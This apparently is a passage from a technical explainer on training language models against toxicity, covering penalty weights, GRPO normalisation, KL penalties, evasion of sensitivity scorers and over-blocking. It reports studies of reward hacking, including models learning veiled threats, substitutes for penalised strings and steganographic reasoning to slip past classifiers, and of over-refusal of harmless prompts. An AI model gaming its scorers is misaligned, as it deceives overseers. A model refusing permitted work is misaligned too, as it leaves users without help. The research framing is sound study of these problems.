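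After the first round of training, the model sometimes refused and answered in the same reply. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it declined, discussed which kinds would be suitable, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and more harmless.

They also trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted λ. In principle, some fixed weight should match the adjusted λ, because for any limit the policy can reach, there is a λ whose optimum just meets that limit. The gap probably comes from how training proceeded, or from not testing any weight between 1 and 2. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

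A limit on the average cost can be met even when some replies are seriously harmful. For example, nine replies with a cost of −5 and one seriously harmful reply with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which meets a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that tighten this rule, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that has to hold with high confidence.

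A limit on violations is easier to interpret when each attempt is scored only as a violation or not. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) scores a violation as 1 and anything else as 0, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1 percent of attempts may break the rule. This scoring treats severe and slight violations the same, and the limit is only as reliable as the classifier used to detect violations.

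### When every reply in a group pays

The method used by Girgis and colleagues builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that does without PPO's critic. The trainer compares each reply's reward R with those of a group of replies to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, sets how much more or less likely the reply becomes:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

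Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for helpfulness, and each contains a slur that carries a penalty of 0.5. Their rewards fall to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, but the mean also falls by 0.5, so the advantages are still 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training therefore makes the most helpful reply more common despite its slur, and a larger λ would cancel out in the same way.

A yes/no penalty gives no training signal when all the replies in a group violate the rule or none do. This is common when violations are very rare or nearly universal. If 1 percent of replies violate the rule and the replies are independent, 96 percent of groups of four contain no violation. At a violation rate of 90 percent, all four replies violate the rule in about two thirds of groups. A graded score helps in those groups because it can separate the worst reply from the others.

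Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a small set of human rewrites, then drew four rewrites per sentence at a temperature of 2.0 for variety. In a comparison without their data filter, skipping the training on human rewrites lowered the share of non-toxic rewrites from 94.8 to 78.1 percent. But using 40 percent of the human examples instead of 20 percent lowered the overall score from 69.6 to 67.3. They suspect that the better-prepared model got all four rewrites right for more sentences, which left fewer sentences to learn from.

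Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel λ. If four replies are equally helpful and one is penalized, the penalized reply gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get 0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. *GDPO* (2026) describes the same loss of information with several rewards, where a pair of replies with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with totals of 0 and 2.

When helpfulness and sensitivity both vary within a group, λ has a weaker effect than its size suggests. In a group with one helpful and one useless reply that contain a slur, and one of each that do not, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the penalty. After normalisation, though, the penalty's effect only doubles, from 0.45 to 0.89, while the effect of helpfulness halves, from 0.89 to 0.45. The ratio between the two is still what the designers chose, but the size of each depends on the other replies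 in the group.

Girgis and colleagues show that this makes an automatically adjusted λ unstable, because changing one weight disturbs all the others. They normalise helpfulness and each cost separately, then combine them using the weights. This kept the policy closer to its limits in a simple grid game, a driving simulation and mathematical problems, but they did not test it on sensitive text. With a graded classifier, separate normalisation can amplify noise. If four harmless replies score between 0.010 and 0.013, it stretches these differences to the same size as differences between 0.1 and 0.9, and the policy learns from them.

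*CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that a reward component with large values can dominate the shared denominator. A penalty computed from raw logits, which may span ten units or more, could outweigh a helpfulness reward that stays between 0 and 1.

### Early results with PPO and Quark

Hugging Face's recipe uses a plain toxicity reward to train older models. The models rarely wrote toxic text at first, with an average toxicity score of about 0.02 for the smallest, so the recipe uses only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 to provoke more of it. The larger models were hard to train and could collapse if the learning rate was too high. In the final test, each model continued 400 toxic comments.

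| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The middle model clearly improved. For GPT-J, the drop of 0.019 is about one standard error, so its true toxicity may not have changed. The recipe includes no measure of fluency or diversity, and Hugging Face recommends checking diversity and fairness before using such models.

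Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, also tried to reduce bias in the scorer. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, trains the reward model to recognise both whether a comment is toxic and which group of people it mentions, so that it relies less on names of groups as signs of abuse. On toxic prompts, the method lowered GPT-2 small's expected maximum toxicity over 20 continuations from 0.642 to 0.174, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it only to 0.487. The results were scored with Perspective, which may share some mistakes with the reward model because the latter was trained on 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw.

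The effect on perplexity depended on the subject, which an average over all prompts would have hidden. Perplexity fell from 81 to 74 for prompts about Latino Americans, but rose from 71 to 78 for prompts about women and from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion, by far the largest increase.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), replaced PPO with a simpler procedure. The program sorts the model's texts into five equal groups by reward and puts a marker for the group in front of each prompt. It then trains the model to predict the text that follows, with a KL penalty. After training, the operator always supplies the marker for the best group. These results are for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts:

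| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.527 | 52% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 13% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 4% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Both training methods reduced toxicity more than DExperts did and raised perplexity much less. The text became somewhat less varied. Deng and Raffel later measured much lower toxicity for the untrained model, probably mostly because Perspective had changed.

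Quark also benefited because Perspective supplied both the training reward and the toxicity scores used in evaluation. Human judges saw smaller differences. They rated Quark's text as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent, and the rest were presumably ties. When they compared Quark with PPO, each was rated less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons.

### Rewarding the original meaning

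A toxicity reward on its own places no value on what the text says. Yu and colleagues' similarity term addresses this for rewriting, where the original sentence shows what the model should keep. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with four values of λ on 671 toxic sentences:

| λ | Non-toxic | Similarity to original | Grammatically acceptable | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 67.2 |
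| 3 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| 7 | 95.2 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 67.3 |

The joint score multiplies the three measures for each sentence and averages the results. Raising λ from 1 to 5 made 21 more rewrites non-toxic and slightly reduced similarity. Yu and colleagues suggest that toxicity stopped falling at λ = 7 because the classifier in the reward missed some insults that the evaluating classifier caught. That is plausible, but the results at 5 and 7 differ by only five sentences, which could be chance.

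Without reinforcement learning, the same model, trained on all the human rewrites, produced output that was 86.1 percent non-toxic and 93.1 percent grammatically acceptable. GRPO with λ = 5 gained about ten points in safety and lost about five in grammar, which the reward did not measure. Human rewrites scored 95.5 for safety, 77.3 for similarity and 88.2 for grammar, and the GRPO model scored higher on all three. It still had trouble with implicit toxicity, which was rare in its training data.

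The similarity term would be harder to use for a chatbot because an answer to a medical question, unlike a rewrite, has no original to compare it with. Rewarding similarity to the question would favour replies that merely repeat it.

### Fluency and diversity at equal toxicity

If one model is less toxic but duller than another, the dullness could come from reducing toxicity or from a fault in the training method. Comparing models at the same toxicity separates the two causes. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison between ordinary PPO and RINSE, using GPT-Neo 2.7B and the same toxicity classifier as Hugging Face's recipe. RINSE estimates how each training sample affects later results, removes the most harmful tenth and trains again.

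| Measure | PPO | RINSE |
|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity | 50.5 ± 5.3 | 43.4 ± 2.6 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| Distinct word triples | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 0.46% ± 0.10 | 0.37% ± 0.13 |

RINSE's text was more varied, so diversity can fall by different amounts at the same toxicity score. The evidence on fluency is weaker because the gap in perplexity is only slightly larger than its uncertainty over three training runs.

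Liu and colleagues conclude that lowering toxicity did not reduce fluency or diversity. But their comparison leaves out the original model, so it cannot show how much fluency or diversity each method lost. Their matching of models by toxicity is also doubtful. They scored toxicity with a separate classifier to avoid grading with the one that supplied the reward, but this classifier was built to detect hate speech in Danish, and the test comments were in English. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in how toxic they sound to an English speaker.

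### What the KL penalty protects

Without the KL penalty, the policy could earn the highest score by repeating one harmless sentence. The penalty also keeps the policy close to text that the scorer can evaluate. Yu and colleagues credit the KL penalty and limits on the size of each update for keeping their model's output fluent, but they report no training run without them.

The protection depends on how far the developers let the policy move from the reference model. Faal and Schmitt adjusted β by up to 1 percent at each step to hold the KL divergence near 18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is a lot for 20 tokens. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the replies the policy produced were about 66 million (e^18) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Discarding 97 percent of the reference model's replies would produce a divergence of only 3.5 nats.

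Answers can become less useful even when the KL divergence is small. In the medical example at λ = 1, the policy has moved 0.57 nats from the reference model, which lowers the reward by 0.14 when β is 0.25, yet the frank answer drops from 60 to 15 percent. The divergence is small because the vague answer was already fairly common. The KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths, and it cannot correct a scorer's mistakes, although some developers update the sensitivity penalty as the policy learns to evade it.

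The KL penalty gives rare text almost no protection. As with a token ban, removing a kind of reply that makes up 1 percent of the reference model's output adds only 0.01 nats of divergence, whether those replies are threats or the only ones in a minority dialect. The penalty will therefore do little to preserve the dialect if the classifier wrongly marks it as toxic. Quark computes the divergence in the opposite direction, weighting by the reference model's probabilities. Cutting a token's probability from 1 percent to one in a million then adds about eight times as much, and the divergence keeps rising as the probability approaches zero.

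### Rare failures

The KL penalty barely resists the removal of rare text, but rare harmful replies are still difficult to train away because the policy has to write a reply before the trainer can penalise it. A failure that occurs once in a million replies has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a training run of 100,000 replies, but would occur about a thousand times in a product that writes a billion.

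Training also reduces a failure more slowly as it becomes rarer. In a simplified case with one bad reply of probability p, the average penalty is λp. Each step lowers the reply's logit by an amount proportional to p, and so lowers p by an amount proportional to p². Reducing p from 1 to 0.1 percent therefore takes about ten times as many steps as reducing it from 10 to 1 percent.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this slowdown in an experiment small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. A small version of GPT-2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and the researchers added up the probability of every continuation that contained a token from a list of mostly swearwords. PPO and a similar method reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

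An alternative method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad replies that the current policy is still fairly likely to write, then lowers their probability. In the same experiment, the probability of a listed word kept falling to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for all methods, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the difference.

RePULSe also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs with two small chat models, of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Each method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe's policy received only half as many updates as with ordinary training. Where the policy was still far from fully trained, having fewer updates could outweigh the benefit. Zhao and colleagues also expect difficulties with models that are already safe, because the second model would find few bad replies to learn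 from. With a more capable model, the search would create a new risk, because developers would have to guard a second model trained to write harmful text.

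## Evasion: lower scores without safer text

When a sensitivity score falls during training, the policy may be writing less sensitive text, or only less text that the scorer recognises as sensitive. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an angry message to a noisy neighbour, and before training the model tends to write a swearword and a threat. The score can fall in four ways:

- The model drops the hostile content and asks for quiet after ten o'clock.
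- It rewords the message, with a milder term for the swearword and the same threat.
- It implies the threat by remarking that it would be a shame if something happened to the stereo.
- It says very little, for example that neighbours should respect each other.

The designers wanted only the polite request for quiet. The reworded and implied threats are evasion because the neighbour still receives a threat. The vague message contains no threat, but it doesn't tell the neighbour what is wrong. A list containing only the swearword would score all four messages 0, so the average score could not show which kind the policy had learned to write.

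Rewording does no harm when the meaning is harmless. If an answer about haemorrhoids says "back passage" instead of "rectum", its sensitivity score falls and the patient learns just as much.

### When training favours evasion

Evasion requires a scorer that misses some unwanted text, a policy that already writes such text occasionally, and another reward that still favours the unwanted content. The formula for the best policy under a penalised reward shows how much each condition matters. In this invented example, β is 0.25 and λ is 1. The open threat and the threat the scorer misses both earn 0.9 for helpfulness, because the user asked for an angry message. The polite complaint earns 0.7 and the vague message 0.4. The scorer gives the open threat 0.9 and everything else 0.

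| | Open threat | Veiled threat | Polite complaint | Vague message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| After training, all three conditions met | 7% | 27% | 48% | 18% |
| The scorer also gives veiled threats 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 65% | 24% |
| Veiled threats start at 0.1% | 11% | 1% | 64% | 24% |
| Threats earn only 0.4 for helpfulness | 1% | 5% | 68% | 26% |
| The scorer wrongly gives the polite complaint 0.9 | 14% | 50% | 2% | 34% |

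When all three conditions are met, the average sensitivity score falls by 85 percent, but the share of messages that contain a threat falls by only 38 percent. A larger penalty would not help, because the penalty never applies to veiled threats. With λ at 10, they would make up 29 percent of messages. Removing any one condition keeps veiled threats at or below about 5 percent.

In the last row, the scorer wrongly flags the polite complaint, which makes both vagueness and evasion more common. Over-blocking causes evasion here because the penalty has removed the best harmless alternative, although the two are often treated as opposite errors.

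The formula describes where training would end up. Real runs are shorter, and a policy can't learn from a reply it never writes, so the starting probability matters even more than the table suggests. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding flaws to a reward. A language model judged answers against a list of criteria, and answers got a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The researchers tried four features on two tasks, with a small model from Alibaba.

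In six of the eight runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues suspect that it never did in the other two because the feature was too rare at the start. During the first 60 steps, the odds of finding the feature were about the same in good and bad answers in the runs where exploitation began by step 116, but in those where it began after step 450, the odds in good answers were little more than half those in bad ones. Six runs are few, but they suggest that a policy will learn evasive wording sooner if that wording already occurs in helpful answers, as euphemisms often do. Because exploitation can start so late, finding none after 100 steps is weak evidence that there will be none by step 500.

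Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised for using particular strings learned substitutes, even when the list of forbidden strings grew (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*). Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found that toxic text without openly offensive words can escape widely used classifiers (*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*).

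In one comparison by Wen and colleagues, the same training run reduced toxicity and increased evasion. The reward consisted only of a classifier penalty and a KL penalty. According to human labellers, the share of toxic replies fell from 54 to 21 percent. But five classifiers missed more of the toxic replies that remained, with their average miss rate rising from 77 to 86 percent. Toxic replies that a typical classifier caught therefore fell by 77 percent, while all toxic replies fell by 61 percent, so the classifiers would have overstated the improvement. The starting model already wrote toxic text that was unusually hard to detect, so an ordinary chatbot should have less room for evasion.

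Designers can also weaken the reward that favours the unwanted content. The method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards a low harm score from a moderation service on harmful prompts, and task completion on harmless and ambiguous prompts. A veiled harmful answer to a harmful prompt therefore earns no more reward than a refusal. This split balanced safety and refusals better than a single preference reward for all prompts, but it depends on sorting the prompts correctly. The request for an angry message would probably count as harmless or ambiguous, so the harm score would not apply to the reply.

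### Penalties that change during training

Designers can't write a penalty in advance for a flaw nobody has noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Dynalize, which adds penalties during training. The experiment concerns bad writing habits, not sensitive content. The main reward model, which had learned from people's choices between pairs of replies, missed some flaws.

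The reward at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and h_j is 1 if the reply shows penalised habit j and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every penalty active at that step, and λ was 0.5, so a reply with three penalised habits lost 1.5.

Two other language models ran the system. Every five steps, the larger one, the proposer, read 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It looked for flaws in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, because training was making those replies more common. It could add one penalty at a time, and only if it had found the flaw in replies to at least two prompts. The smaller model, the judge, checked every reply against all active penalties. The system retired a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

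Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, with 512 replies per step, on two tasks. In one, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model predicted which reply clinical psychologists would prefer. In the other, it wrote short stories. The researchers estimated true quality using separate benchmarks graded by a language model.

| | Counselling (1–6), best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories (0–100), best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
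|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the runs without penalties had higher reward-model scores (1.00 against 0.92 for counselling, and 12.19 against 10.93 for stories) but lower benchmark scores. A developer who watched only the reward would have chosen the worse model in both cases. Both penalised runs also finished slightly below their best checkpoints, so the penalties didn't stop the decline entirely.

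The proposer also graded the benchmarks, so its grades could have favoured replies without the habits it had criticised. Two other models therefore regraded the counselling conversations, and Dynalize's lead at the end of training was about as large or larger. Each method was run only once in each set-up, so some of the gap could be chance, but the pattern also held when the model trained on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies.

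Some of the habits were single words. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until the system added a penalty on filler openings. Almost every story from the unpenalised model eventually included "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single reply or story, so someone who read only one would have had no reason to object.

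The habits spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of the model's private reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. On new counselling prompts, replies from the penalised model still averaged almost two of the 20 listed habits, compared with more than four without penalties. This is a clear improvement in prose style, but a similar reduction would be less reassuring if the penalised habit were making veiled threats.

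The experiment shows that an unnoticed flaw in a scorer can dominate a policy's output within 200 steps, and that a penalty aimed at a particular habit can sharply reduce that habit. But the method depends on a model recognising the habit in a small sample. If a habit occurs independently in 10 percent of replies, a sample of 32 has about an 84 percent chance of containing it for at least two prompts. For a habit in 1 percent of replies, the chance is 4 percent. Implied hostility may be rare as well as hard to recognise, and the judge that enforces the penalties misses some cases too. Retiring penalties is also riskier for sensitive content. In the story task, the system had to reintroduce a penalty on excessive length. If it had to do the same with a penalty on threats, the model would already have resumed writing them.

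### Coded language on moderated platforms

People adapt to filters too. In 2012 Instagram hid search results for some tags used by communities that promoted eating disorders, and added warnings to others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) tracks these communities through 2.5 million posts. Users largely abandoned the banned tags, but they created hundreds of variants of the 17 restricted terms. Posts with the variants received 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community did.

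The count of banned tags would have made the policy look successful. It is less clear that the ban made the community worse. The most committed members may have been the most likely to adopt new tags, which would also explain the greater engagement and darker content.

Coded language can have a harmless meaning. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. About 80 percent of the channels altered words. Most of the altered words concerned violence, death or crime in the films, but creators also disguised words such as "first", apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims. Words about killing had the highest alteration rate, but they still appeared in plain form about 94 percent of the time.

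Zhao also restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial tools that warn creators about sensitive terms. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, but raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone. Disguise can't explain the misses, because the tools received the plain words. The creators thought different words were risky from those the tools flagged. An executive at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said that its language restrictions applied only to online selling and that some supposed bans were rumours. A developer who added every coded spelling to a word list would therefore penalise many people for describing a crime film.

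Disguising words to avoid a filter can also make a message harder for its audience to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, created 700 messages by altering 20 false claims about COVID-19 to different degrees. They tested whether seven language models could detect the misinformation and recover the original words. Both tasks generally became harder as the alterations increased. Because the experiment tested language models rather than people, the point at which human readers would lose the meaning remains uncertain.

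During training, a policy gains little from text so obscure that it earns no reward from the helpfulness model, but it can gain from text that the helpfulness model can interpret and the sensitivity scorer cannot. This is a good reason not to pair a powerful reward model with a small sensitivity classifier. Language models are also likely to assign some coded language a nonzero probability before this training begins, because they have learned from web text in which people use it.

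Coded language also changes over time. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) notes that material once considered innocuous can become associated with eating disorders after a cultural event. A frozen scorer can therefore become less accurate even if the policy stays the same.

### Checking the scorer

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate the policy with a classifier that was not used in training. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train a policy and the other to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Lambert distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training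 examples.

Stronger evaluators can show how much of the gain in score is false. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against written criteria. A panel of three more capable models checked the same answers but had no influence on training. The researchers measured how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

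A better scorer helps a lot, but the two judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion. An evaluator can share these weaknesses. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained against one classifier also evaded four others more often. Even an evaluator with different weaknesses becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose a checkpoint or adjust λ.

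A stronger judge can't make up for incomplete criteria, either. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators preferred it to the original only if they used the written criteria; those without the criteria preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training improved completeness but reduced factual correctness and conciseness. Likewise, if a written safety policy forbids only explicit threats, a judge that applies it perfectly will pass every veiled threat.

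Using several scorers in the reward makes a blind spot harder to exploit. Suppose three classifiers each miss 30 percent of veiled threats, and the trainer applies the penalty if any of them flags the text. All three miss only 2.7 percent of the threats if their errors are independent, but still 30 percent if they miss the same ones. Adding classifiers can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, independent errors would raise the combined rate to almost 6 percent. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that combining reward models mitigates reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

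Trainers can also vary what the reward measures. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out about 30 or 50 percent of the reward criteria during training. This reduced reward hacking in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and kept their replies more varied, with no measurable loss on the original task. A trainer could similarly switch sensitivity scorers at random, though the experiments did not test that.

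Developers can also retrain a scorer on the text it missed. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies to a classifier's training data. A similar classifier trained without those replies caught 36 percent of the veiled toxic replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The new one caught 82 percent and also did slightly better on the older test set. But the researchers did not train another policy against the improved classifier to see whether the policy would learn to produce toxic text that the classifier still missed.

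Baldo and colleagues did carry out that second step with their counselling reward model. To the original 30,000 or so pairs of replies, they added about 15,000 that each matched a good reply with one showing a penalised habit. Training against the new reward model again raised its score while the benchmark first improved and then declined. Most of the habits found this time differed from the earlier ones. The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so the test did not reveal the problem. Updating a reward model once fixes known errors, but a developer who keeps training has to keep checking for others.

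Someone ultimately has to read the replies to check for evasion. If 1 percent of them are evasive, a reader needs a random sample of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1 percent. Developers can direct readers to replies on which two scorers disagree, but part of the sample has to remain random because both scorers may make the same mistake on a text. Comparing the old and new models' answers to the same prompts side by side also makes vague replies easier to notice. Reading many replies together helps reveal repeated patterns, since an "Okay" at the start of a single reply looks normal.

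## Over-blocking: harmless text and requests suppressed

Reading a model's replies can reveal evasion, such as a veiled threat, but not the harmless text that the model no longer writes. Researchers detect that loss by testing how well the model still predicts harmless text, or by sending it harmless requests and counting the refusals.

### What detoxified models stop writing

Two studies from 2021 showed that lowering a toxicity score can also suppress harmless text by and about minorities. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages. They then trained more copies on versions of C4 that excluded every page Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, kept only 22 percent of the pages.

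They compared the models' loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. If filtering raises the loss on some kind of text, the model assigns that text a lower probability and will write it less often. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.9 on the pages that Perspective rated most toxic, which was the aim. It also raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic pages, a 19 percent increase in perplexity. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

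Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others, creating new gaps and widening old ones. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss rose the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and their loss also rose more.

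Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), using methods that don't require training a model from scratch. They applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic comments to a medium-sized GPT-2. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

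The researchers varied the strength of GeDi's steering and measured perplexity on pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in the two dialects. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering. Perplexity probably rose overall partly because the methods had learned from online comments and the test used tweets. But both halves of each pair were tweets, so this difference alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the dialects.

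Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare each model's text with that of the original GPT-2. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. For this test, the researchers added a fourth method, which drew ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style for African American English prompts. People preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often on those prompts as on white-aligned English ones.

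A detoxified model may therefore serve people worse just because they write in the dialect. Xu and colleagues argue that these users would have to switch to white-aligned English to get good results. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Loss can also hide a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that filtering a model's output can't raise the loss per token by more than

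−(1/n) ln ε

where n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the lowest chance that the filter gives any text of getting through. Suppose a faulty filter accepts only one in 100 texts that mention actresses. For a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, much less than the 0.17 that the strictest training filter added to harmless pages. Yet the filtered model would write about a hundredth as many such texts as before. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is poor evidence that there is none.

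### What remains after strong filtering

Welbl and colleagues also checked whether people agreed with the automatic toxicity scores. Their strongest combination without PPLM used the strictest training filter and generated up to four continuations, keeping the first that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. This cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation among 25 from 44 percent to 1 percent. Human ratings of toxicity also fell.

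After strong filtering, few continuations still scored above 0.75, and human raters considered most of those harmless. When the model with the strictest training filter produced continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent of them contained the word "gay".

Much of this happens because the filtering works. As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the classifier's flags. If a developer keeps training until those false alarms disappear too, the model will mainly learn not to mention gay people.

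The automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. With the strictest training filter, 22 percent of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14 percent of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap. Their average scores were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores. Relying on Perspective would therefore have led to even heavier filtering of African American English.

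The models in both studies were raw text predictors, so the exact losses may not apply to a current chatbot. But newer moderation systems still make the kind of error that caused those losses, misclassifying identity words and reclaimed slurs, and a model trained on their scores can learn the same mistakes.

Developers can now annotate harmful pages instead of deleting them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful documents and inserted short comments in which an imagined assistant reflects on what it has just read. Their models, of up to 3 billion parameters, resisted attempts to get around their safety training better than a model trained without the harmful documents, and generally avoided excessive refusals. Keeping the documents should also preserve more text by and about minorities, but the evaluation concentrated on values, safety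 and general ability, and did not compare dialects.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Chatbots often over-block by refusing a request, and refusals are easier to count. The two best-known tests for false refusals use harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. For instance, a question about how to kill weeds might be paired with one about how to kill a neighbour. A model that refuses both has probably reacted to the word "kill", while answering both would show that it is unsafe. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 machine-written prompts. It includes a hard set of 1,319 harmless prompts and a contrast set of 655 toxic ones.

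Some models refuse the hard harmless prompts almost as often as the toxic ones. In Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita's *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 88.6 percent of the hard harmless prompts and 98.6 percent of the toxic ones. On about 250 prompts from the hard set that most of the eight models refused, refusal rates ranged from 13 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 94 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

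OR-Bench's hard set contains prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so these figures don't show how often models refuse in ordinary use. On 40 everyday prompts without harm-related words, Qwen3.5-4B refused only 0.3 percent of the time. A false refusal rate is therefore useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many of its patients' questions a chatbot will decline.

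Low refusal rates are also hard to measure. The 88.6 percent comes from an automatic judge that correctly recognised 94.2 percent of the non-refusals in a set of replies labelled by people. At that accuracy, a model that never refused would seem to refuse about 6 percent of prompts. This error hardly matters for Qwen3.5-4B, but it would hide the difference between two models with true rates of 1 and 3 percent.

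### How one word can cause a refusal

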